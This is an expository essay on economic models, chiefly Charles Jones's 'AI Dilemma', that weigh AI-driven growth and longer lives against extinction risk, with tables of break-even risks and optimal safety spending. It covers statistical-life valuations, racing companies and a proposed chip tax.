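US agencies value each death prevented at about $10 million or more, and Jones uses $10 million in his work on AI. Dividing that by the 40 years an average adult has left gives $250,000 per year of life. Jones's growth model sets yearly consumption at about $40,000, so he values a year of life at about six years of consumption.

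The estimate that a year of life is worth six years of consumption is rough. The average American consumed about $56,000 in 2023, which lowers the estimate to about 4.5. With γ at 2, the largest extinction risk that unlimited wealth could justify then rises from 14 percent to 18 percent. Dividing $10 million by 40 also assumes that people value a year of life 40 years from now as much as this one. If they discount later years at 3 percent, each year has to be worth about $430,000 for the total to reach $10 million.

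### What longer lives are worth

To value a medical advance, economists add up the value of each remaining year of a person's life, weighted by the chance of living to see it and usually discounted. They then repeat the calculation with the lower mortality the advance would bring. The difference is what the person should be willing to pay for the advance.

Murphy and Topel (2006) used this method in *The Value of Health and Longevity* to estimate that the rise in life expectancy after 1900 was worth more than $1.2 million to the typical American in 2000. The gains since 1970 alone added about $3.2 trillion a year to national wealth, equal to about half of GDP, though GDP doesn't include them. They also estimated that cutting cancer deaths by 1 percent would be worth about $500 billion. At that rate, eliminating cancer deaths would be worth about $50 trillion.

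*The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer* (Philipson, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer and much higher estimate. It assumes that US cancer deaths fall steadily from 2030 and reach zero by 2040. By 2064 Americans would have gained 339 million years of life, which the researchers value at $580,000 each, for a total of $197 trillion, or $125 trillion discounted to 2026. Their value per year is high, and they don't discount the later years of each person saved. They value preventing the death of a 45-year-old woman who could have lived to 75 at $17.4 million, while agencies use about $10 million for a whole adult life.

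*The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) extends Murphy and Topel's model to cover aging itself. It values the life of an American between 25 and 65 at $11.5 million. A 40-year-old would pay about $199,000 for an extra year of life if health went on declining as it does now (like Swift's Struldbruggs, who never die but keep getting frailer). If the year came from slower aging, it would be worth $334,000. An extra year of good health without a longer life would be worth more, about $430,000. Forecasts that mention only lifespan therefore leave out much of what people would pay for.

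Their best-known result is that slowing aging enough to add one year to US life expectancy would be worth $37.6 trillion. Adding ten years would be worth $367 trillion, or about a third of GDP every year. Scott, Ashwin and colleagues later studied several countries in *International gains to achieving healthy longevity* and valued one extra year at about 4 to 5 percent of GDP annually.

The $37.6 trillion total looks too low by the researchers' own figures. It consists of $29.7 trillion for everyone alive at the time and $7.9 trillion for people not yet born. But the lowest value they give for any age is $178,700, for a newborn, and multiplying that by about 325 million Americans gives $58 trillion, almost twice the $29.7 trillion. The values for individuals seem more reliable than the total.

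For a 40-year-old, the first ten extra years from slower aging are worth about $3.1 million, on top of a life worth $11.5 million, so the break-even risk is 3.1 / (11.5 + 3.1), or about 21 percent. Counting years instead of dollars gives almost the same answer, since adding ten years to 40 remaining years gives 10 / (40 + 10), or 20 percent. The two results agree partly by luck, because discounting lowers the dollar value of distant years while better health raises it.

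Curing cancer alone would justify much less risk. Philipson and colleagues put its total discounted value at about $360,000 per American. If a life is worth $10 million, that would make an extinction risk of about 3.5 percent acceptable, but only if nobody could cure cancer without dangerous AI.

### Pricing AI's health gains

These estimates value an outcome regardless of its cause. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply the method to the health gains that AI would bring. Recent work has focused on cancer and aging instead. For example, *Economic impact of biomarker-based aging interventions on healthcare costs and individual value* estimates that, in one scenario, a program that tracks how fast people age would be worth about 3.2 million Swiss francs per person, with more than 60 percent of that value coming from better health.

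The closest equivalent for AI is a set of forecasts that don't assign dollar values. In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reported that the median expert expects US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly and 85 if it progresses slowly. The median expert also expects rapid progress to mean about 1.1 million fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050.

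Scott and colleagues value ten extra years of life at $367 trillion, but they assume that aging slows at once. If the whole gain came in 2100 instead, discounting at their 2 percent interest rate would reduce its present value to about $85 trillion. That figure leaves out growth in population and incomes, and most of the people who would benefit haven't been born. It also includes only what fast AI would achieve beyond slow AI.

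The cost of life-extending treatments would have to be subtracted from any dollar value placed on longer lives. Coey (2026) thinks AI might make slower aging barely achievable, but only with huge investment, with health care taking a large and growing share of GDP.

### How much to spend on avoiding extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it less likely to kill them. At the same $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person in the US (about $85,000). That money would protect decades of life, though, and people could spread the cost over time. If the danger came within 10 to 20 years, spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year could be appropriate.

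Jones also compares AI with Covid, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response, by working, traveling and shopping less. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so spending a similar share of GDP to reduce it might be worthwhile. Jones admits that 4 percent may not have been the right amount. The comparison understates the harm of extinction in one respect, because Covid mostly killed old people, while extinction would take about 40 years of life from the average person.

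His model has one person standing for everybody. This person divides income between consumption and safety for a number of years, after which everyone either dies or lives on. If x is the amount spent, the extinction risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is how well the money works. The person should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. At that point,

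s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where s is the share of income spent on safety, η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 percent more, and V is the value of remaining life in years of consumption, about 180. With an η of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, both of which Jones considers low, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent.

His main calculation assumes a 1 percent risk that arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

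| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

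Putting the 5 percent median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers into the same equation gives about 33 percent of GDP.

Spending nothing can also be the best choice when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it, because even the first dollar then buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 0.24 percent.

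To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1 percent (more than $310 billion a year for the US) in about two thirds. With risks up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he couldn't give an exact number but that the right amount was far more than current spending.

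Jones's weakest input is how much spending on safety research would reduce the risk. Nobody has measured this, so he draws it from a very wide range. His results are good evidence that avoiding a small chance of extinction is worth a lot of money, but much weaker evidence that any particular budget would be well spent.

Growiec and Prettner calculate that, with γ at 1, people in a world made rich by AI would pay 70 percent or more of their consumption every year to eliminate a 10 percent risk of extinction after a century.

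### What governments pay to stop asteroids

Jones's method treats extinction as the sum of all the individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that governments act on this view, and tests the doubt against what they spend on protection from asteroids, which could also kill everyone.

By her rough calculation, the US spent less than $2 billion on defense against asteroids from 2015 to 2024, including a 2022 mission that changed the path of a harmless asteroid. She guesses that these efforts halved the danger, lowering an American's chance of dying in a major strike by about 12 in a million over ten years. Among 340 million people, that is about 4,000 fewer expected deaths. Even if the cost was $3 billion, the country paid about $0.75 million for each life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

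People may mind extinction less than the same number of separate deaths, or they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Chevalier notes that only 9 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defense at all, so the low spending on it doesn't reflect public opposition. Spending is also low because a country that deflects an asteroid protects every other country too, which tempts the others to let it pay. She expects this problem to be worse with AI, because a country that ignored the risk could also make money by developing AI faster.

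Her figure also rests on guesses, and it shows only what a government paid, while Jones asks what a government should pay. But anyone who uses the value of a statistical life because it reflects real choices has to explain why real choices about extinction look so different.

### Large risks, poor people and future people

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from risks of about 1 in 10,000, so it's a poor guide to risks of 10 percent. In Jones's welfare formula, with γ set to 2 and a year of life worth six years of consumption, a 1 percent risk of extinction lowers welfare about as much as a 6 percent cut in consumption for life. Multiplying by ten suggests that 60 percent more consumption would make up for a 10 percent risk, but under the formula consumption would have to triple.

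| Extinction risk | Extra consumption needed, by multiplying | Extra consumption needed, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 6% |
| 5% | 30% | 46% |
| 10% | 60% | 200% |
| 14% | 84% | 4,200% |
| 20% | 120% | No amount is enough |

Each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, so the compensation people need for accepting a risk rises faster than the risk itself. Each dollar given up also hurts more than the last, which limits what people will pay to avoid a risk. By the same formula, people would give up about 38 percent of their consumption to avoid a 10 percent risk, but would want 200 percent more consumption to accept one. The dollar value of a risk could therefore differ about fivefold depending on whether AI companies have to compensate the public for it or the public has to pay to remove it.

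The average value also does not reflect differences in health. According to *Mortality Risk, Insurance, and the Value of Life* (2018), severe illness can raise the value considerably, and treatment can be worth up to five times as much as prevention that extends life equally. AI that cured sick people might therefore be worth more than the standard figures imply.

Adding up the values that individuals place on their own longer lives can also mislead. Jena, Mulligan and colleagues point out in *The Value of Life in General Equilibrium* that living to 78 among people who also live to 78 is different from living to 78 where most people die at 48. A larger and older population changes the economy, which may affect a significant part of the value of longer lives.

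The value of a statistical life also rises with income, because richer people can afford to pay more for safety. Rapid AI progress might prevent 1.1 million deaths a year in 2050, mostly in poor countries. At $10 million each, preventing them would be worth $11 trillion a year. If the value is proportional to income, the life of someone living on $2,000 a year is valued at about a forty-third of the average American's, and the total falls to about $260 billion. Weighting dollars by how much they are worth to the people who have them corrects this. At γ = 1, a dollar is worth 43 times as much to the poorer person, which brings the total back to $11 trillion.

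Converting the value of a statistical life into welfare is hard even for one country over time. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses growth in the value of a statistical life to estimate how much better American lives have become since 1940. Its main estimate is that lifetime welfare has risen more than fivefold. But if the correct interest rate is four percentage points higher than the one the paper uses, welfare has fallen by more than half.

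The method relies on wages and surveys, so it leaves out people who haven't been born unless researchers add them separately. Scott and colleagues include them, and in their estimate future Americans receive about a fifth of the benefit from slower aging. Jones leaves them out of his main calculation of the risk. Comparing the two results would therefore mean counting future people when they gain from AI but ignoring them when extinction prevents them from existing.

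When Jones includes future generations, he adds only one, the size of today's population, and values each life in it at twice the remaining life of the average American today. Even this modest addition raises the optimal spending to reduce extinction risk from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

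## Jones's model: faster growth against extinction

In his work on safety spending, Jones assumes that people will build advanced AI. In an earlier model, he examines whether they should use it at all, and for how long. He circulated the model as a working paper in 2023 and published it as *The AI Dilemma* (2024) in *American Economic Review: Insights*.

### How long to run the AI

In the working paper's simple model, a planner who wants to maximize total welfare has an AI that makes consumption grow at a yearly rate g while it runs, but each year of use carries an extinction risk δ. Jones sets g at 10 percent, about five times the rate at which American incomes have grown over the past 150 years, and says this gives AI the benefit of the doubt.

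The planner chooses the number of years, T. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and risk arrive at once. With probability e^(−δT), everyone survives and consumes c₀ × e^(gT) every year from then on, where c₀ is consumption today. Otherwise everyone dies, which counts as zero.

It makes sense to keep going as long as another year gains more than it loses. Another year raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit is worth u′(c), the marginal utility at that level of consumption. The same year destroys the whole of u(c) with probability δ. The AI should therefore keep running while

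δ × u(c) < g × c × u′(c).

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives

v(c) < g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 for the average American today, and it rises as people get richer because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. The planner should stop when v(c) reaches g/δ. The rule doesn't depend on population size or the discount rate, because doubling the number of people or the weight on their future doubles both the gain and the loss.

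With growth, g, of 10 percent and an extinction risk, δ, of 1 percent a year, g/δ is 10, so the AI should run until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. How long this takes depends on risk aversion, γ.

At γ = 1, v(c) is 6 + ln c, taking today's consumption as 1. It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, or when consumption is 55 times today's level. That takes 40 years at 10 percent growth, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. For comparison, American incomes have risen about 18-fold since 1870. According to Markus' Academy (2023), a summary of a lecture by Jones, a 55-fold rise is roughly what the world achieved in the last 2,000 years.

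At γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and marginal utility is 1/c², so v(c) is 7c − 1. It equals 6 today and reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or 1.57. That 57 percent rise in consumption takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent risk of extinction. At γ = 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years, which raises consumption by 27 percent and carries a 2 percent risk of extinction.

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never turns the AI on, whatever γ is.

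### Changing the made-up numbers

Jones says his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent are "completely made up". The table applies his rule to other yearly risks, keeping growth at 10 percent.

| Yearly risk | γ = 1: years of use | γ = 1: total risk | γ = 2: years of use | γ = 2: total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 2.6% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
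| 1.5% | 6.7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1.4% |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At γ = 1, a safer AI leads to a higher total risk, because the planner runs it for much longer. The total approaches 63 percent as the yearly risk shrinks towards zero. At γ = 2, the total never rises above about 5.4 percent for any growth rate, because it depends only on the ratio of g to δ. The made-up numbers therefore greatly affect how long the planner should use the AI, but a planner with γ = 2 won't accept a large total risk under any of them.

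The answer "never" is sensitive to the assumed value of a year of life. It applies when the yearly risk is above g/6, or about 1.7 percent. If a year of life is worth only 4.5 years of consumption, as newer consumption data imply, a planner with γ = 1 would accept a 2 percent yearly risk for about five years.

Two other simplifications favor using the AI. The planner can switch it off at any time, keep all the wealth and face no further risk, though people might not be able to switch off an AI capable of killing them. The model also has no growth without AI, whereas at the usual 2 percent a year, Americans would be 57 percent richer in about 23 years without it.

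Tom Houlden's forum post *The AI Dilemma* (2024) includes that ordinary growth and lets the risk build up over time. With γ just above 1, the planner uses AI for 15 years instead of 37. At γ = 2, under Jones's usual discounting, the time falls from 4.5 years to zero.

### A single launch, and infinite wealth

In Jones's second model, growth is 2 percent a year without AI. The planner chooses once between launching the AI and never having it. If the planner launches it, everyone dies at launch with probability δ. Jones solves for the break-even risk, the value of δ at which the two choices are equally good, so he doesn't have to guess δ.

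At γ = 2, welfare in any year is 7 − 1/c, and in Jones's setup each year counts about 2 percent less than the one before. If consumption were infinite from the start, welfare would be 7 every year, which adds up to 7/0.02, or 350. With finite consumption, welfare is lower by 1/c each year, and this shortfall shrinks as people get richer. The total shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25, with 2 percent growth and 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 8, with 10 percent growth.

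Total welfare is therefore 325 without AI, about 342 with 10 percent growth and 350 with infinite wealth. The break-even risk is 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth (1 − 325/342) and 7.1 percent for infinite wealth (1 − 325/350).

Infinite wealth would justify a 14 percent risk of extinction if consumption otherwise stayed at today's level. Ordinary growth would close half of the gap in well-being over time, so the justified risk falls by half, to 7.1 percent.

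The table gives Jones's results, plus a row for γ = 1.5 that uses the same formula.

| γ | Break-even risk, 10% growth | Break-even risk, infinite wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so the break-even risk for infinite wealth is 100 percent. Even a one-in-a-million chance of infinite wealth then outweighs everything people have now.

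Jones has since given lower break-even risks. In *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), the transcript of a talk published by the San Francisco Fed, he puts the break-even risk for 10 percent growth at 2 percent when γ = 2 and 0.5 percent when γ = 3. Lower discounting is a likely reason, since Houlden describes a later version of the model in which the planner can discount future generations at a lower rate than people discount their own later years. Cutting the discount rate in the working paper's formula from 2 percent a year to 0.55 percent gives similar results, 2.4 and 0.7 percent. A lower rate gives more weight to people in the distant future, who would be rich even without AI, so AI would add little to their welfare while extinction would take away all of it.

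### Can γ carry this much weight?

Moving γ from 1 to 2 cuts the break-even risk for fast growth from about a third to a twentieth. Economists estimate γ from choices, such as investing and buying insurance, in which people stand to gain or lose part of their income. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) puts the measured value at around 1.5, which would make the break-even risk about 10 percent. But a person's attitude to losing a tenth of their savings may be a poor guide to how much they would enjoy being 55 times richer, and a worse one to how much danger they would accept to get there.

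A more direct test is to ask how many years of life someone would give up for unlimited wealth. Take an American with average consumption and 40 years left, who values each year equally and expects no raises. At γ = 2 they would give up at most one year in seven, or a little under six years. At γ = 1.5 they would give up ten, and at γ = 1 they would give up almost all 40 for a single afternoon of unlimited wealth. Few people would make that last trade, but six years and ten both sound like reasonable answers, and the corresponding break-even risks differ by a factor of two.

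Jones reasons in the other direction, from the model's result to his own preferences. He says in the talk that the one-in-three result taught him "I'm not log utility at all", because he would never take that chance. This is a sensible way to learn about one's own preferences. However, if people choose γ because they dislike the risk that another value would justify, the model can't be independent evidence that they are right to dislike it. They can still use the model to see what else their choice implies. If γ = 2, for example, unlimited wealth would improve an average American's life by only a sixth.

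γ also describes how one person feels about their own gamble. A commenter in the forum discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* asks whether extinction should carry a penalty beyond everybody's utility going to zero. In Jones's model, a penalty as large as all the welfare people would have had without AI would cut the 4.9 percent to about 2.5.

### Who would accept more risk

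The value of a year of life rises faster than consumption, so poorer people should accept more risk for the same growth rate. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption. If the AI carried a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, they would want it to run for about 11 years, accepting a total extinction risk of 11 percent. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 times their annual consumption and would never turn the AI on.

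In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an interview published by the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones explains that an extra thousand dollars matters much more to a poor person than to a rich one. He concludes that poorer countries might tolerate more risk from AI than the United States would.

The direction seems right, but the formula gives absurd results for very poor people. At γ = 2, utility is negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year on Jones's figures. At γ = 3, the threshold is about $11,000. Under either value, the life of someone in sub-Saharan Africa on $2,000 a year counts as worse than death. Jones fitted his numbers to the average American, so they can't be used to determine how much risk the world as a whole should accept.

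People with a lower γ also accept more risk, whatever their income. Jones suggests that this could describe the people building AI. His slides for a business audience, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), put the question "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" next to the 33 percent result. If developers had a γ of 1 and the public a γ of 2, the developers would accept a total risk more than seven times as high for the same AI, and the public would face the same chance of dying as the developers.

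The model also gives everyone the same share of the growth, which another forum commenter calls "laughably naïve". If only a tenth of people got the 10 percent growth and everyone else stayed at 2 percent, the break-even risk for society at γ = 2 would fall from 4.9 percent to about 0.5 percent, while that tenth would still be willing to accept a 4.9 percent risk.

### Large benefits and large risks in the same worlds

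Jones points out that AI is most likely to be dangerous in the same scenarios where it raises living standards enormously. Both outcomes require an AI that can do research and make plans better than people can, so an AI too weak to threaten anyone probably won't raise growth fivefold.

The break-even risk in Jones's model applies only if AI becomes powerful enough to cause either faster growth or extinction, so it can't be compared directly with an overall estimate of extinction risk. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent, which we can treat as a risk of extinction for simplicity. That is close to the model's break-even risk of 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth at γ = 2. But if there is only an even chance that AI ever becomes that powerful, an overall risk of 5 percent implies a 10 percent risk if it does, about twice the break-even level.

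For the same reason, someone who thinks the risk is tiny because AI will turn out to be an ordinary technology can't also count on 10 percent growth, though people often argue for AI this way.

### Growth that arrives late

Jones has since argued that the benefits could arrive more slowly than the dangers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Most products depend on many tasks, and the tasks that machines can't yet do hold back the rest. In slides from the same year, he calculates that an infinite amount of software would make the US only 2 percent richer, because software is about 2 percent of GDP. Growth takes off only once AI has automated nearly all of the weak links, but a bad actor needs to break only one, for example by using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

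According to Princeton (2026), Jones and his coauthor Christopher Tonetti find that explosive growth is possible but could be delayed by about 75 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) says Jones has strong reasons to expect slow gains. Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13 percent growth by 2040, but Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 percent by then, arguing that AI will be general enough to take over the remaining tasks sooner than Jones expects.

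Delaying the faster growth greatly changes the break-even risk if the danger still comes at launch. The table uses the formula from Jones's launch model, with growth staying at 2 percent until it jumps to 10 percent.

| Fast growth begins | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 25 years later | 26% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| 75 years later | 11% | 0.25% | 0.02% |

After 75 years of ordinary growth, people would be more than four times as rich as they are now, so at γ = 2 or 3 more money would add little to their well-being. Even infinite wealth, if it arrived after 75 years, would justify an extinction risk of only about 0.4 percent at γ = 2.

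If Jones is right about weak links, his 2023 results were too favorable to AI, at least on wealth. Better medicine is a separate benefit. If it halves mortality, his break-even risk rises to about 25 to 30 percent when γ is 2 or 3.

### More people instead of richer ones

Jones's planner takes the total view, so people born later count as much as people alive now, apart from discounting. But the working paper keeps the birth rate the same with or without AI, which harsimony finds odd. An AI that could double lifespans could presumably change birth rates too, and some people would count digital minds as part of the population.

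In the simple model, Houlden shows that each percentage point of extra population growth offsets one percentage point of extinction risk. If the risk is 1 percent a year and AI also adds 0.5 percent a year to population growth, the planner acts as if the risk were 0.5 percent. At γ = 1, the planner runs the AI for 140 years instead of 40, and the chance of extinction over that time is 75 percent. If the extra population growth equals the risk, the planner never switches the AI off.

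harsimony changes the launch model in the same way. The starting point is Jones's result with longer lives included, a break-even risk of about 30 percent. If the population would grow by 1 percent a year without AI and 2 percent with it, the break-even risk rises to 52 percent. Faster population growth pushes it up in a straight line until the planner accepts near-certain extinction. As harsimony notes, a planner who kept facing such choices would end up with nobody left.

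The post's remedy is to apply risk aversion to population size as well, so that each additional person counts for less. Using the logarithm of the population lowers the break-even risk to 36 percent, and a more cautious formula lowers it to 8 percent.

The 36 percent result is flawed because harsimony sets today's population to 1 to simplify the algebra. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the calculation gives no weight to the people alive at launch. With the real population of about 8 billion and a discount rate of 3 percent, the logarithmic version gives a break-even risk of about 10 percent. Nearly all of that comes from greater wealth, because raising population growth from 1 to 2 percent adds little to the logarithm of 8 billion. Population growth is therefore a weak reason for a planner with this kind of risk aversion to take the risk.

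### One planner or several companies

All of these calculations assume that somebody can decide for everyone, which harsimony calls "a big if". Jones agrees that the real situation looks more like a race. In the San Francisco Fed talk, he says the head of an AI company might reason that stopping would not prevent extinction, because five others would carry on. The executive might also think that they should be the one to build the AI because they care about safety more than most people, and that success would make them the most famous person in history.

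This can lead to more risk than anybody wants. Suppose five companies each add 2 percentage points of extinction risk, and only the heads of companies that continue get 10 percent growth in their own consumption. At γ = 2, the break-even risk is 4.9 percent, so each of them would accept a 2 percent risk. Together they create a risk of about 10 percent, which none of them would accept for the same reward. The public also faces this risk, without having had a say.

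Jones proposes a large tax on the chips used to train AI models, with the revenue going to safety research. He suggests a tax of ten times the chip's price, because companies already pay so much that a 10 percent tax probably wouldn't slow them down. He expects the objection that China would race ahead, and answers that China doesn't want to kill everyone either. He thinks the US and China could agree to tax chips and let outside experts verify it, as they might with nuclear weapons. He admits that the tax would also delay a cure for cancer.

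## Why longer lives change the answer in Jones's model

If γ is 2 or more, wealth alone justifies only a small extinction risk in Jones's launch model. The second half of the working paper adds medical advances. Jones reasons that an AI capable of producing 10 percent growth might also cure cancer and heart disease, so he assumes it halves the yearly mortality rate, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Because he uses the same rate at every age, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200. The extinction risk still occurs only once, at launch.

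| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives raise the break-even risk about sixfold at γ = 2 and fourteenfold at γ = 3. They also make γ much less important, since raising it from 2 to 3 then lowers the break-even risk by less than three percentage points. In his interview with SIEPR, Jones called the increase in break-even risk, from about 4 percent to 25 percent or more, the surprise of the model.

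### Lives against lives

Extra consumption adds less value as people get richer, so at γ = 2 even unlimited wealth makes a year of life only a sixth better. An extra year of life, however, is worth as much as any other year lived at the same standard. Someone whom AI saves from cancer gains years of life, which are also what someone killed by AI loses. Jones says that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", and Markus' Academy describes the choice as "lives vs lives" instead of "lives vs consumption".

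One line of arithmetic gives most of the result. If consumption never changed, total welfare would be proportional to 1 / (discount rate + mortality rate). Jones sets the discount rate at 1 percent, so the sum is 0.020 without AI and 0.015 with it. The break-even risk is

1 − 0.015/0.020 = 25 percent.

That is the break-even risk with no gain in consumption. At γ = 2, the ordinary 2 percent growth that Jones assumes raises it to about 26 percent, and raising growth to 10 percent adds the remaining three points.

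The same logic applies when AI carries a yearly risk. A person's chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ + m)T), where δ is the yearly extinction risk and m is the mortality rate, so it depends only on the sum of the two. If AI raised the yearly extinction risk by half a percentage point and lowered the mortality rate by the same amount, everyone's chance of survival would be unchanged. In slides from July 2025, Jones writes that "each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I."

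### Why caring about the future can raise the acceptable risk

If AI brings only wealth, a planner in Jones's model who discounts the future less has more to lose from extinction and should be more cautious. When Jones lowers the discount rate from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, the break-even risk for infinite wealth falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at γ = 2 and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent at γ = 3.

Jones subtracts the birth rate from the discount rate, so the result can be negative. Each person's future years count for less, but more people will be alive to enjoy them.

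If AI also halves mortality, the same change in the discount rate raises the break-even risk to 91 percent at both values of γ. The new discount rate plus mortality is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it, and 1 − 0.0005/0.0055 is about 91 percent. If the sum with AI fell to zero, welfare with AI would be infinite while welfare without it stayed finite, so any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking.

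Most of this gain comes from population growth. Suppose births run at 1 percent a year, which keeps the population steady without AI. If mortality halves and the birth rate doesn't change, the population grows by 0.5 percent a year forever and is about 150 times as large after 1,000 years. People alive at launch would receive less than 5 percent of the total welfare.

Jones answers this objection with his example of constant births and no discounting. Doubling every lifespan in that example doubles total welfare, which justifies an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. That is still an enormous risk, but it is well below 91 percent, so the growing population made a large difference.

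The later version of the model, with the separate discount rates that Houlden describes in *The AI Dilemma*, gives an even lower break-even risk. If people discount their own lives at 1 percent a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years makes each life a third more valuable. Every generation gains equally, so the break-even risk is 25 percent however much the planner cares about the distant future. Jones also says in his 2025 slides that the result holds even if the social discount rate falls to zero.

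The 91 percent figure therefore depends on a population that grows forever. Without that growth, the figure is between 25 and 50 percent, depending on how much people discount their own old age.

### Would AI halve mortality?

To see how much medicine could matter, Jones assumes that AI would halve mortality. He describes this as a large change and offers no evidence that it would happen. The table varies the assumption, using the one-line formula with constant consumption.

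| Assumption about mortality | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| AI halves it at launch (Jones) | 25% |
| AI cuts it by a quarter | 12.5% |
| AI cuts it by a tenth | 5% |
| There is an even chance that AI halves it | 14% |
| AI halves it 25 years after launch | 17% |
| AI halves it 50 years after launch | 11% |
| AI halves it at launch, but other medicine would have done so in 50 years | 16% |
| AI halves it at launch, but other medicine would have done so in 25 years | 10% |

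The delays matter because drugs take more than a decade to reach patients, while Jones's model puts the extinction risk on the first day. The last two rows matter because safer medical tools might eventually achieve the same results.

Halving mortality would also do much less for real people than for people in the model. Among adults in rich countries, the yearly risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age. Halving it would give each adult the risk of someone eight years younger and add about eight years to their life, compared with 100 in the model. For someone with 40 years left who counts every year equally, eight more years would justify a 17 percent risk of extinction, while doubling their remaining years would justify 50 percent. Raising life expectancy to 200 would take something close to a cure for aging.

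These corrections are large enough to reverse the decision. harsimony collected published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe and found a median of 25 percent. A planner who took that as the extinction risk would launch the AI in Jones's original model, where the break-even risk is about 30 percent. With any one of the corrections in the table, the planner would not launch it, even if the AI also brought 10 percent growth.

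### Longer lives or more people

In the working paper, mortality affects welfare only by changing how many people are alive, so one person who lives for 200 years counts the same as two people who live for 100 years each, one after the other. Suppose AI halves the mortality rate and people respond by having fewer children, so that the birth rate falls from 1 to 0.5 percent and the population stays the same size. The longer lives then add nothing to welfare in Jones's formula, and the break-even risk at γ = 2 drops from 29 percent back to 4.9 percent.

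Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion in *The Paradox of Doom*, where they study how death and extinction affect the weight people give to the future. They assume a constant yearly mortality rate, m, and a constant yearly extinction risk, M. A selfish person discounts the future at the rate m + M. Somebody who cares equally about all their descendants can offset their own death by having children, so if each generation replaces the last, their discount rate is just M. The same is true of a planner who cares about everybody.

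They also consider the "selfish gene" view, in which a person values relatives by how many genes they share. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so one child only partly makes up for your death.

The table shows how much extra yearly extinction risk each of them would accept in return for cutting mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent, if the population stays constant. The middle row is for the case where children offset half of the mortality rate.

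| Point of view | Discount rate | Extra yearly extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | M + m | 0.5 points |
| Genetic lineage | M + about half of m | 0.25 points |
| Family line, or all of humanity | M | None |

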